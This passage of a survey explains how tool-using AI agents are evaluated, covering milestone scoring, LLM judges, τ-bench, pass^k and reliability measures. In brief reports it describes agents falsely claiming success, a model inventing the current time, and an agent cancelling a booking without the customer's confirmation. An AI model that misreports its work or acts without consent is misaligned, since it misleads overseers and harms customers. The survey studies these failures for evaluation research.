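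It is often easier to write down a partial order, which fixes the sequence only where one step needs another. The parallel tasks in TRAJECT-Bench are the extreme case, with no required order at all. GRAFT's edge legality rate doesn't need a reference for the task. It is the share of consecutive pairs of calls that the tools' dependencies allow. Once someone has mapped those dependencies, the rate can be computed for any task. But it measures only whether a sequence could run, so an agent could score perfectly while doing the wrong task in a permitted order.

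A third approach is to require certain events and leave the rest of the run to the agent. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, call these events milestones. In one scenario, a user asks a phone assistant to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. The run has four milestones:

1. The settings database shows that mobile service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right inputs, before or after the first milestone.
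3. It calls the messaging tool with the right inputs, after both of those.
4. The message database then contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text.

For each milestone, the scorer calculates a similarity between 0 and 1 with each turn of the run. It then finds the pairing of milestones and turns that has the highest average similarity while keeping the milestones in their required order. An agent that first tries to send the message, gets an error, turns on the service and tries again can still get full marks. Extra calls don't lower the score, and Lu and colleagues report the number of turns separately.

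They also define minefields, events that must not happen:

score = average milestone similarity × (1 if the run hits no minefield, otherwise 0)

In one scenario the agent has a tool that calculates the difference between two times but no way to find out the current time. GPT-4 made up the current time and called the tool, which reduced its score to zero. An agent that does very little can score well on minefields, as it can on safety tests that count only harm. On the tasks with missing tools, the small model Mistral 7B scored 76.8 and GPT-4o scored 42.0, although their overall scores were 29.8 and 73.0 respectively. Lu and colleagues attribute such results to models failing to make tool calls.

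On the airline run, two milestones could be the reservation lookup followed by the cancelled booking in the database. The recorded run would then get full marks despite the extra call, but the agent that cancelled before looking would not. Someone still has to decide whether the lookup is necessary. If the customer's profile also showed when she booked, even this looser test would again penalize a valid alternative by requiring get_reservation_details.

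That kind of decision makes milestones laborious to write. Two experts produced ToolSandbox's 1,032 scenarios. One wrote them, and the other played the agent to check the milestones. Lu and colleagues limited the benchmark to 34 tools partly to keep this work manageable. They say the writing is hard to scale up because it took deep knowledge of the tools and many rounds of revision.

An average over milestones also needs a cut-off for success. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) uses ToolSandbox and, following earlier work, counts any score above 0.55 as a success. A run could miss one of the four milestones above entirely and still pass with 0.75.

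Other researchers keep the single reference but give it less weight. EnvFactory trains agents on a weighted sum of two scores, one for how well the calls match the reference and one for the final database, minus a penalty for long runs. *Choosing Before Acting*, a 2026 paper on planning, uses a model judge that treats the reference as one of several possible solutions.

### Writing the requirements automatically

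Kamiński and colleagues combine several of these remedies and use language models for most of the writing. An agent pursues a goal on live servers. If it succeeds, a language model turns its run into a list of requirements: effects that some suitable tool must produce, values that must appear in a tool's result, any forbidden effects, and a partial order. Software then scores the original run against this list and discards the task if the run fails, which happened for about a quarter of the tasks. In a hand check of 100 tasks, 98.9% of the requirements traced back to a successful call in the original run, and all of those requirements were necessary.

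They tested 24 models on 750 tasks and counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded in all three attempts. Scores ranged from 7% to 51%. The average score fell from 39% on tasks that needed one or two tools to 23% with three or four and 13% with five or more. Matching against a single path therefore cannot fully explain the decline with length in TRAJECT-Bench, although errors compound here too.

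Similar tools confused agents less than the earlier failure list might suggest. Agents scored about 40% on tasks built around a single look-alike tool, which were among the easiest, and about 14% on the hardest tasks, which required choosing among servers and combining several steps. Scores fell by 16 to 23 points when agents had to find the tools they needed in the full catalogue of 1,168.

Qwen3.7-Max had the top score, 51%. The only Anthropic and OpenAI models tested were small ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 (41%) and GPT-5.4 mini (26%), so 51% is not a good estimate of what the best agents of 2026 can do.

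To give every model the same conditions, Kamiński and colleagues replay recorded results instead of calling the live servers. A call that has no counterpart in the recording returns an error, so an agent that finds a new valid path still fails. An agent that stops to ask the user a sensible question can also fail. Scoring on live servers would allow new paths, but the servers keep changing. When the researchers re-ran a sample of 246 reference runs, only a third of the completed calls gave the same result as before.

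Human reviewers checked all 750 results from one model, Qwen3.6-35B, and agreed with the scorer 74% of the time. They agreed with about 95% of its passes, so most disagreements were over runs that the scorer failed but the reviewers considered good. If the scorer passed about half of these runs, the reviewers would have passed roughly 70%.

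## Using a language model to judge a trajectory

Human reviewers recognised good runs that Kamiński and colleagues' scorer had failed. But people can't read every run, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. In TRAJECT-Bench, the judge only compared final answers with recorded ones. A judge can also grade a whole run when no reference exists or when many paths are valid.

The judge's prompt usually contains the task, any rules the agent had to follow, some or all of the trajectory, and a rubric of questions to answer. For the airline run, the rubric might include whether the agent cancelled the right booking, whether the fare rules allowed it, whether the customer agreed first, and whether any call was unnecessary. A good judge could detect the missing confirmation, which none of the measures in the previous section can do. But it would need to see the messages as well as the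 calls, and it might not check for a confirmation unless the rubric included a question about one.

### How TRACE scores a run

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, argue that models judge badly when they have to read a long, unstructured record. Their method, TRACE, first sorts the record into an "evidence bank" and then asks the judge narrower questions:

1. After each tool call, the software adds an entry to the bank with the tool's name, the inputs and the result.
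2. For each step, the judge reads the agent's written reasoning and checks whether the entries from earlier steps support it. The share of unsupported steps is the hallucination rate.
3. If a tool was unavailable, the judge checks whether the agent noticed and tried a sensible alternative. This is adaptivity.
4. If the final answer was correct, the judge picks out the smallest set of entries needed to reach it. Efficiency is the number of entries in that set divided by the number in the whole bank.

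The bank for the airline run would have three entries. If the judge considered get_user_details unnecessary, efficiency would be 2/3. If the agent had reasoned that "the customer has confirmed" before cancelling, the judge should mark that step as a hallucination, because nothing in the bank supports it. However, the bank holds only tool calls, so it wouldn't contain a real confirmation from the customer either. Using TRACE on conversations would require adding the messages to the bank.

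Kim and colleagues needed runs with known flaws to test the method. They started with the reference trajectories of GTA, a benchmark of tool tasks that often involve images. They used GPT-4o to list other valid orders for the calls, then to rewrite runs to include wasted steps, unsupported reasoning, or a switch to another tool after one failed. They kept only the runs that three models all judged valid. This left 761 runs, including 168 with no added flaw or tool failure.

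The table shows how often judges labelled a step correctly, with TRACE and with a plain prompt that contained the whole run:

| Judge | Efficiency, plain | Efficiency, TRACE | Hallucination, plain | Hallucination, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1% | 94.6% | 89.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| o3-mini | 90.2% | 94.1% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 96.0% |
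| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7% | 70.5% | 89.6% | 93.8% |

The four larger models scored 97% or more on adaptivity with TRACE, but did about as well without it. On a second set of 735 runs, TRACE raised the smallest model's efficiency accuracy by 19 points and changed the others' by less than 2.

These percentages are weak evidence that the judges catch flaws, because most steps in the test set are sound. If each of the 171 inefficient runs had one wasted step out of five and the other runs had none, a judge that never flagged anything would score 95.5% on efficiency, more than any judge in the table. Measuring how well TRACE catches flaws would require separate rates for flawed and sound steps. There is better evidence that it avoids false alarms. On efficient runs that differed only in the order of their calls, where the correct score is 100, the Claude judge's average was 98.7.

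When Kim and colleagues applied TRACE to real agents, the judges' scores for the same runs sometimes differed widely. For efficiency, o3-mini gave the Llama 3.1 8B agent 0.46 and GPT-4.1 gave it 0.74. The Mistral 7B agent had an almost perfect hallucination score but answered only 1.5% of requests correctly, because it tended to give up early.

### Comparing judges with people

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents and had experts label each one as a success or failure. They then tested 12 judges against these labels. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were ones the experts had labeled failures.

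The benchmarks' own code-based checks erred in the other direction. They had a precision of 84% but recognised only 56% of the successful runs. For example, when a user asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city, the code rejected a full sentence that named the park because it accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park". On the WebArena benchmark, the GPT-4o agent's success rate was 42% according to experts, 50% according to a GPT-4o judge and 26% according to the official code.

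A newer test, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), covers 931 runs by agents that operate Android phones, across 68 apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each run and settled their disagreements by discussion. Wang and colleagues combined six ways of prompting a judge with five models and compared the verdicts of the 30 resulting judges with the human labels. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The best judge was Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt that contained the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots. More elaborate methods were not consistently better.

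Some judges were strict and others lenient. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five existing judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, there were 48 such runs. In 30 of them, the judges had marked a successful run as a failure, often because they relied too much on the last screenshot. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78, and in 71 the judges had marked a failed run as a success. They might overlook a condition in the request, such as finding the *nearest* car park. The choice of judge could move an agent by up to 13 places in the rankings.

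### How judge errors affect a success rate

A judge can report nearly the right success rate while misjudging many runs. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and 700 of them are truly successful. The judge passes 90% of the good runs and 20% of the bad ones:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good runs | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Bad runs | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

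The judge's verdicts give a success rate of 69%, one percentage point below the true rate, although 130 of them are wrong. The rate is close because the judge failed 70 good runs and passed 60 bad ones, so the errors almost cancel out. They still matter to a developer who wants to use the 690 passed runs as training examples, because the agent failed in 60 of those runs.

The errors cancel only because the agent happens to be about this good. In general,

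reported success = s × t + f × (1 − t)

where t is the true success rate, s the share of good runs the judge passes and f the share of bad runs it passes. The same judge would report 83% for an agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time, and 41% for one that succeeds 30% of the time. It would shrink a real gap of 60 points to 42. In the weaker agent's case, 140 of the 410 passes would be wrong, which gives a precision of 66%. The low precision that Lù and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect how often their agents failed. It doesn't by itself show that their judges were worse than those of Wang and colleagues.

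If s and f are known, the formula can be turned round to correct the reported rate:

t = (reported success − f) / (s − f)

Here that gives (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.70. The correction works only if the judge has the same error rates on the new agent as on the runs used to measure s and f.

### What the judge sees and what it is asked

Lù and colleagues found that judges readily accepted an agent's account of what it had done. One agent had to apply a search filter, failed several times, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

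Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied this problem in 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In most of the benchmark's domains, agents claimed success in almost half of the runs they failed. Advani tested how well five judges detected these false claims with five kinds of prompt. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the judges seemed to rely on confident closing language. A simple program based on word frequencies scored 0.83.

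Showing the judge more of the run can help. *trajectory-judge* (Hadi Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on a simulated refund desk. Mohammadi copied correct runs and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that received only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the original, correct runs just as often, so it couldn't distinguish the two. When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

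The wording of the rubric also mattered. Mohammadi's judge caught all 50 wrong tool choices when told to check each step, but only 6 when it was shown every step and told to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. Even when told to check each step, the judge missed most invented promises. Mohammadi added one to the reply in 50 runs, and the judge flagged only nine, eight of which used the same sentence about a voucher.

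Inserted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones, which is another reason to be cautious about TRACE's test set. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught 44 of the 50 early stops he had inserted, but only 6 of the 13 that occurred when a real agent ran the refund desk. The sample of natural early stops is small, and the same model was both agent and judge.

A model used as both agent and judge may show self-preference, a tendency to favour its own text. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists this among the known faults of judges, along with a bias toward long, fluent and confident answers. The TRACE results allow a rough check because four models served as both agents and judges. Leaving aside Mistral 7B, which mostly gave up, all four judges gave o3-mini the best hallucination score. This shows no sign of self-preference,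 but checking a step against listed evidence leaves less room for it than answering an open question about quality.

### Locating the step that went wrong

A developer with a failed run usually wants to know where it failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find this point. Its dataset, Who&When, has 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *DeFA* (2026) gives an example from the dataset in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12. The decisive error comes at step 16, when another agent compares two rankings wrongly, and step 19 gives the resulting wrong count.

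Labelling these failures took three experts about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using a model to find the mistake. One gave the model the whole log, another showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and the third had it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. At best, the models named the responsible agent correctly 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) found similar difficulty in *TRAIL*, where the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on 148 human-labelled records.

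Mohammadi's judge did far better. It detected 209 faults in which the agent had taken a wrong action, and it named the right step for all of them. But the runs it judged were about six steps long and had one inserted fault each, while a long run can contain several mistakes that the agent later corrects or makes worse.

Newer methods add analysis before the final judgment. *FALAT* (2026) traces which steps depend on which before choosing one, and reports consistent gains over direct prompting on Who&When. AgentRx, described in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), has a model write conditions that a correct run should meet, checks every step against them, and gives the results to the judge. Zhang and colleagues tested models that are now old, so their 14% figure is probably too low for current ones. Even so, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026)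 still calls prompted judges costly and potentially unreliable on long runs.

### Checking a judge before relying on it

The most useful precaution is to have people label a sample of runs and compare the judge's labels with theirs. In *Skill Coverage* (2026), two people first labelled the sample independently to test whether the rubric was clear enough for humans to agree on. The judge then labelled the same sample, and the researchers finalized its prompt and used it on the full set only after that check. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs using the same information as the judge, without seeing its verdicts.

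A sample of 100 can still be too small. If it contains 30 bad runs and the judge passes six of them, the estimate of f is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 39%. Putting those limits into the correction formula above, with s fixed at 90%, gives a true success rate between 59% and 74%. It therefore makes sense to include extra failed runs in the sample and estimate s and f separately.

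A second judge from another developer helps against self-preference and may reveal where verdicts depend on the choice of model. *iPrefBench* (2026) regraded all its runs with a second model, which agreed with the first on 96% of the rubric's criteria. Two judges can still share a mistake. In the tests on Android runs, 17 bad runs passed under most methods with both GPT-5-mini and Qwen as the judge. Asking the same model several times helps even less. Mohammadi took the majority of three verdicts and found no measurable gain at three times the cost.

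There is little reason to use a judge for a question that code can settle. In the airline case, code can check whether JK9O19 is cancelled, whether any other booking changed, and whether the customer booked less than 24 hours earlier. A judge is more useful for deciding from the conversation whether "go on then" was an explicit yes.

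## Scoring the end state over repeated runs

Code can check whether JK9O19 is cancelled and whether any other booking changed, so a benchmark can score only the final database and accept any sequence of calls that produces the right result. τ-bench, the source of the airline example, works this way. It also introduced pass^k, which measures whether an agent succeeds on every repeated run rather than just once.

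### How τ-bench works

In 2024 Yao and colleagues built two simulated businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each has a database, a set of tools, a written policy and a simulated customer. The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and six of the airline's 13 tools can change the database.

The agent's instructions contain the policy, but the tools enforce only part of it. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, even though the free baggage allowance depends on the customer's membership level and cabin.

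GPT-4 plays the customer. Its hidden instructions describe who the customer is and what she wants. It sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. The model writes new messages in each run, so the same task leads to slightly different conversations. A run ends when the customer has finished or the agent has taken 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls.

In one shop task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so she can't do both. Her instructions are to ask how much each option would save and choose the one that saves more. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. The end state is therefore correct only if the agent has returned the bottle, sent the refund to her credit card and changed nothing else.

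The score for a run is

reward = database match × required information

where each factor is 0 or 1. The database must be identical to the one the benchmark's authors recorded. The agent's messages must also contain certain pieces of text, here "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that returned the bottle but told the customer she would save "about $54" would score zero. An agent that gave both figures but swapped them would pass, as long as she still chose the return.

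This scoring only works if each task has exactly one correct outcome. If the customer's instructions didn't mention a payment method, she might choose a different one in each run and the final database would vary. Yao and colleagues drafted each set of instructions, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on it, read the result and revised the wording until they found no ambiguity. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked those the agent rarely or never solved. They acknowledge that relying on one model for this may have introduced bias.

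### Scoring the airline runs

The customer in the airline example didn't ask for any information, so only the database matters. The five runs that the sequence measures scored earlier come out like this:

| Run | Final database | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded run, with the extra lookup | JK9O19 cancelled | 1 |
| Cancels first, looks up the reservation afterwards | JK9O19 cancelled | 1 |
| Cancels without any lookup | JK9O19 cancelled | 1 |
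| Looks up the reservation and stops | Unchanged | 0 |
| Makes the reference's two calls, but for the wrong reservation | Another booking cancelled | 0 |

This is a clear improvement in some ways. Unlike the sequence measures, the database comparison fails the agent that cancelled the wrong reservation and distinguishes a cancellation without a lookup from a run that changed nothing. It also doesn't penalise the harmless extra lookup.

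The recorded run passes even though the agent never asked the customer to confirm. The agent that cancelled before it knew whether the rules allowed it also passes, because the customer happened to have bought her ticket less than 24 hours earlier. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success, and give the example of an agent that issues a return without the customer's explicit agreement.

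A rule therefore affects the score only if breaking it changes the final database or the required information. If the customer had bought her ticket three days earlier, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that cancelled anyway would fail, while an agent that did nothing would pass.

### The 2024 results

Yao and colleagues tested 12 models, running each task at least three times. These figures are now of historical interest only:

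| Model | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.2% | 34.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 10.8% |

They also read 40 failed runs by GPT-4o in the shop. Four failed because of mistakes in the customer's instructions. In 20 of the other 36, the agent entered a wrong input or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In nine it made the wrong decision, often because it had misunderstood a rule, and in seven it handled only part of the request. One customer wanted to correct the address on all her orders, but the agent stopped after checking one.

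Another experiment removed the policy from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's score in the shop fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, but its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. An agent can apparently handle most of the shop's tasks with common sense, but an airline's baggage rules are hard to guess. A high score in the shop is therefore weak evidence that an agent reads and follows a policy.

### pass^k and pass@k

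A company that deploys an agent needs to know how consistently it handles the same request, as well as its average success rate. Thousands of customers may make that request, and each has only one conversation with the agent. Yao and colleagues defined pass^k as the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k, common in tests of code generation, is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds.

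Both can be estimated by counting. Suppose an agent runs a task n times and succeeds c times. Write C(n, k) for the number of different groups of k runs that one can pick from the n. Of these groups, C(c, k) contain only successes, so for one task

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

A group contains no success only if all its runs come from the n − c failures, which gives

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

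The benchmark's score is the average of these values over all tasks.

With eight runs and six successes, there are 70 possible groups of four. Fifteen of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Since there are only two failures, every group of four includes at least two successes and pass@4 is 1. The two measures start at the same value and move apart as k grows:

| k | pass^k | pass@k |
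|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |

Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power, which here gives 0.75^4 = 0.32, overstates pass^4 on average. The observed rate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low by chance, and an error upward raises the result more than an equal error downward lowers it. Counting groups of four separate runs avoids this bias because the probability that all four succeed is exactly pass^4. The result for a single task is still crude. With eight runs, pass^8 can only be 0 or 1, so the measure is informative only as an average over many tasks.

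Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k. Suppose one agent always solves the same three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 75% chance of solving any task:

| | Always solves three quarters of tasks | Solves every task three times in four |
|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| pass^4 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| pass^8 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| pass@4 | 0.75 | 0.996 |

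The first agent is easier to deploy in customer service, because the company can find out which requests the agent can't handle and send those to a person. The second would be more useful for writing code that has good automatic tests, because a developer can run it four times and keep an attempt that passes. Reporting pass@4 for a customer-service agent gives it three extra chances that a real customer wouldn't allow.

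These two agents mark the limits of pass^k, which can't be higher than the average success rate p or lower than p to the power k. With GPT-4o's average of 61.2% in the shop, pass^8 could have been anywhere from 2% to 61%. It was just under 25%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

Pass^k is expensive to measure when k is high, because pass^8, for example, requires at least eight runs of every task. In 2024, a run in the shop cost about 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer, so eight runs of all 115 tasks would have cost about $560. The airline is cheaper to run but has only 50 tasks, so changing the outcome of one task in every run moves its score by two points.

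### Customers who also have tools

In τ-bench only the agent can change anything, but in technical support the customer often has to do part of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds this to the benchmark, with 114 new tasks for a phone company. The simulated customer has 30 tools for inspecting and changing a simulated phone. If her mobile data has stopped working because the phone is in airplane mode, the agent can't switch that off. It has to work out what might be wrong, ask her to look at the status bar and talk her through the fix.

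Software generates these tasks by combining simple faults. Each fault has a call that causes it, one or more calls that fix it, and a condition that should hold after the fix, such as the phone being connected. The software checks that the conditions hold after all the fixes, and not before. This produced 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues chose a balanced sample.

The phone tasks also use a looser form of end-state scoring, in which code checks only the listed conditions instead of comparing the whole database with a recorded one. This allows for different ways of fixing the phone, but it could miss side effects. An agent that restored the connection but also made an unrequested change to the customer's account might pass if no condition covered that change, although it would fail a full comparison.

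GPT-4.1 solved 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, but only 34% of the phone tasks. To find out how much of the difficulty came from dealing with the customer, Barres and colleagues gave the agent a written summary of the problem and control of all the tools, including the customer's. GPT-4.1's score then rose by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. Communication wasn't the only obstacle, though, because scores fell sharply as tasks needed more actions, with or without a customer.

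The simulated customer can also make mistakes. Two people reviewed each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both agent and customer:

| | Conversations reviewed | Any customer error | Error that prevented success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Phone company | 50 | 16% | 6% |

The phone customer was more reliable, probably because the tools limited what the customer could do and report. Checking the status bar returns a fact about the simulated phone, so the customer doesn't have to invent one.

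These errors limit the maximum score, and they matter more for pass^k than for a single run. If 12% of the shop runs contain a customer error that makes success impossible, even a perfect agent can't score above 88%. If the errors hit runs at random, its pass^4 would be 0.88⁴, or about 60%, and its pass^8 about 36%. If they always hit the same tasks, both would stay at 88%. The true effect is probably between these two cases, and smaller when a better model plays the customer. A falling pass^k may therefore partly reflect an unreliable customer.

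### τ³-bench and current scores

Sierra, the company whose researchers created τ-bench, released a third version of the benchmark in March 2026. Its announcement, *τ³-Bench* (2026), describes corrections to the existing tasks and the addition of banking tasks and a voice version. The benchmark now has 375 tasks in four businesses, according to Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026).

The corrections make older scores hard to compare with newer ones. According to *Τ-bench*, an online encyclopedia article, Sierra reported changes to 27 airline tasks and 26 shop tasks. When Sierra reran some unchanged models on the corrected tasks, their airline scores rose by roughly 14 to 20 points, so an airline score is of little use without a version number. The change in shop scores ranged from a slight fall to a rise of about 5.5 points.

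In the original tasks, the agent's instructions contain all the rules, but in the bank tasks the agent has to search for them in 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens of text. Some of the agent's tools also appear only in these documents. To resolve a disputed payment, for example, the agent may have to find the right dispute policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. The score still depends on whether the agent made the right changes to the database.

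At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the bank's tasks. When Sierra gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the success rate rose only to 40%. Search is therefore only part of the difficulty. Agents often failed to draw the right conclusion from the rules even when they had them.

By 13 May 2026, according to Barres, in *news*, the best score had risen to 37.4%. These are the highest scores Sierra reported in spring 2026:

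| Test | Best pass^1 | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original kinds of task, in text | About 85% | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Bank, in text | 37.4% | GPT-5.5 |
| Original kinds of task, by voice | 67% | xAI's grok-voice-think-fast-1.0 |

The text and voice scores in the first and last rows come from Sierra's post on voice agents, which also shows how quickly voice agents have improved since August 2025, when the best one scored 30%. Voice agents face the same tasks and scoring as text agents, but the caller may interrupt, have an accent or be on a bad line. If the agent mishears one letter of a confirmation code, it can't identify the customer, and everything after that fails.

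The original tasks no longer separate the strongest text agents very well. Less than a year after τ-bench came out, Sierra reported that the best models were already passing 80% on the retail tasks. The banking tasks leave more room for improvement, particularly in reliability. Sierra's May update reports a pass^1 of 37.4% for GPT-5.5, while the best pass^4 is 20.6%, up from 9.3% at launch.

An agent with a 37.4% success rate would have a pass^4 of only 2% if it had the same chance on every task, and 37.4% if it always solved the same tasks. Assuming that GPT-5.5 also holds the best pass^4, its score is about halfway between these extremes. It can complete some of the bank's tasks dependably, but on many others a customer's result would depend on luck.

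### Repeated runs on live servers

All versions of τ-bench use simulated databases, which the software can restore to the same state before each run. Real tool servers change between runs, so Kamiński and colleagues replay recorded results instead.

On a live server, an agent could pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday because a hotel had sold out or a search service had changed its ranking. Its pass^k score would fall even though the agent behaved the same way both times.

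Kamiński and colleagues required success in all three attempts, so their scores are pass^3. Qwen3.7-Max's 51% therefore isn't comparable with the 85% above, which is pass^1. Even if the tasks were equally difficult, part of the difference would be due to pass^3 being the harder measure.

### Measuring reliability separately

pass^k combines how capable an agent is with how steady it is. An agent that learns to solve more tasks will usually have a higher pass^k even if it is just as erratic on the others. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, try to separate the two. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, and chose twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

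Consistency is about whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. For outcomes, the measure is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs of a task that succeeded, again averaged over tasks. With five runs per task, as in their experiments, the possible values are:

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
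| 4 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1 |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, because the measure is meant to separate reliability from ability. The score is therefore meaningless without the success rate. It is also slightly too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeded or failed at random, with equal probability, would average 0.2 over five runs instead of zero. An early version of the paper calculated the measure incorrectly, so figures quoted from that version may differ from the corrected ones.

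Other consistency measures compare an agent's trajectories across runs. One compares how often each kind of action occurs, and another applies the normalised edit distance described earlier to two runs instead of a run and a reference. If the airline assistant looked up the reservation and then cancelled it in one run, and took the same actions in the opposite order in another, it would score 1 on the frequency of actions and 0 on their order. Another consistency measure is how much the cost, time and other resources vary between runs.

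Robustness is the success rate after a small change in conditions divided by the success rate before it, with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task's instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as field names and data formats.

Predictability is about whether an agent knows when it has failed. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was. They then measured two different things:

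- Calibration compares confidence with success. If an agent is 80% confident on a set of tasks, it should succeed on 80% of them.
- Discrimination is the probability that a successful run got a higher confidence rating than a failed one.

An agent that always reports 80% confidence and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify which runs to check. The predictability score in the overall average reflects both calibration and how well the ratings separate successes from failures. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. This agent would score 0.84. An agent that always failed and always reported 0% confidence would score 1.

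Safety here means how often an agent breaks a rule during a legitimate task and how serious the breach is, not how it responds to an attack. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaved well 99% of the time and did something disastrous in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average.

### What the reliability tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. They concluded that two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA.

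The results are more mixed when each measure is taken separately. Outcome consistency was modest for every model, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Most handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but some were still sensitive to a reworded request. Calibration improved noticeably in newer models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

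Their conclusion that reliability lags behind capability is plausible, but the size of the gap depends partly on how they define reliability. When an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0, although most people would call the change in success rate progress. Two of the three robustness measures were also close to their maximum for most models, so they had little room to rise. An average of such measures could stay fairly flat while agents became much more dependable.

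Rankings from the project's website show how much the definition matters. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* puts an agent with a 32.1% success rate in fourth place for consistency, ahead of one with 72.3%. With five runs per task, the success rate and outcome consistency are enough to work out pass^2, which is given in the last column for the top five:

| Rank for consistency | Success rate | Outcome consistency | pass^2 |
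|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.1% | 0.77 | 76% |
| 2 | 59.2% | 0.65 | 48% |
| 3 | 80.8% | 0.65 | 70% |
| 4 | 32.1% | 0.69 | 22% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 0.58 | 59% |

The fourth agent is consistent largely because it keeps failing the same tasks. With that agent, two customers making the same request would both get what they wanted 22% of the time, compared with 59% for the fifth agent. Pass^k is the more useful measure for a company choosing between the two agents. Outcome consistency is more useful for a developer who already knows the success rate and wants to find out whether failures come from particular tasks or from chance.

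The reliability an agent needs also depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful coding assistant, because a programmer reviews its code. The same agent would be much less acceptable in the airline's chat window, where a wrong cancellation takes effect at once.

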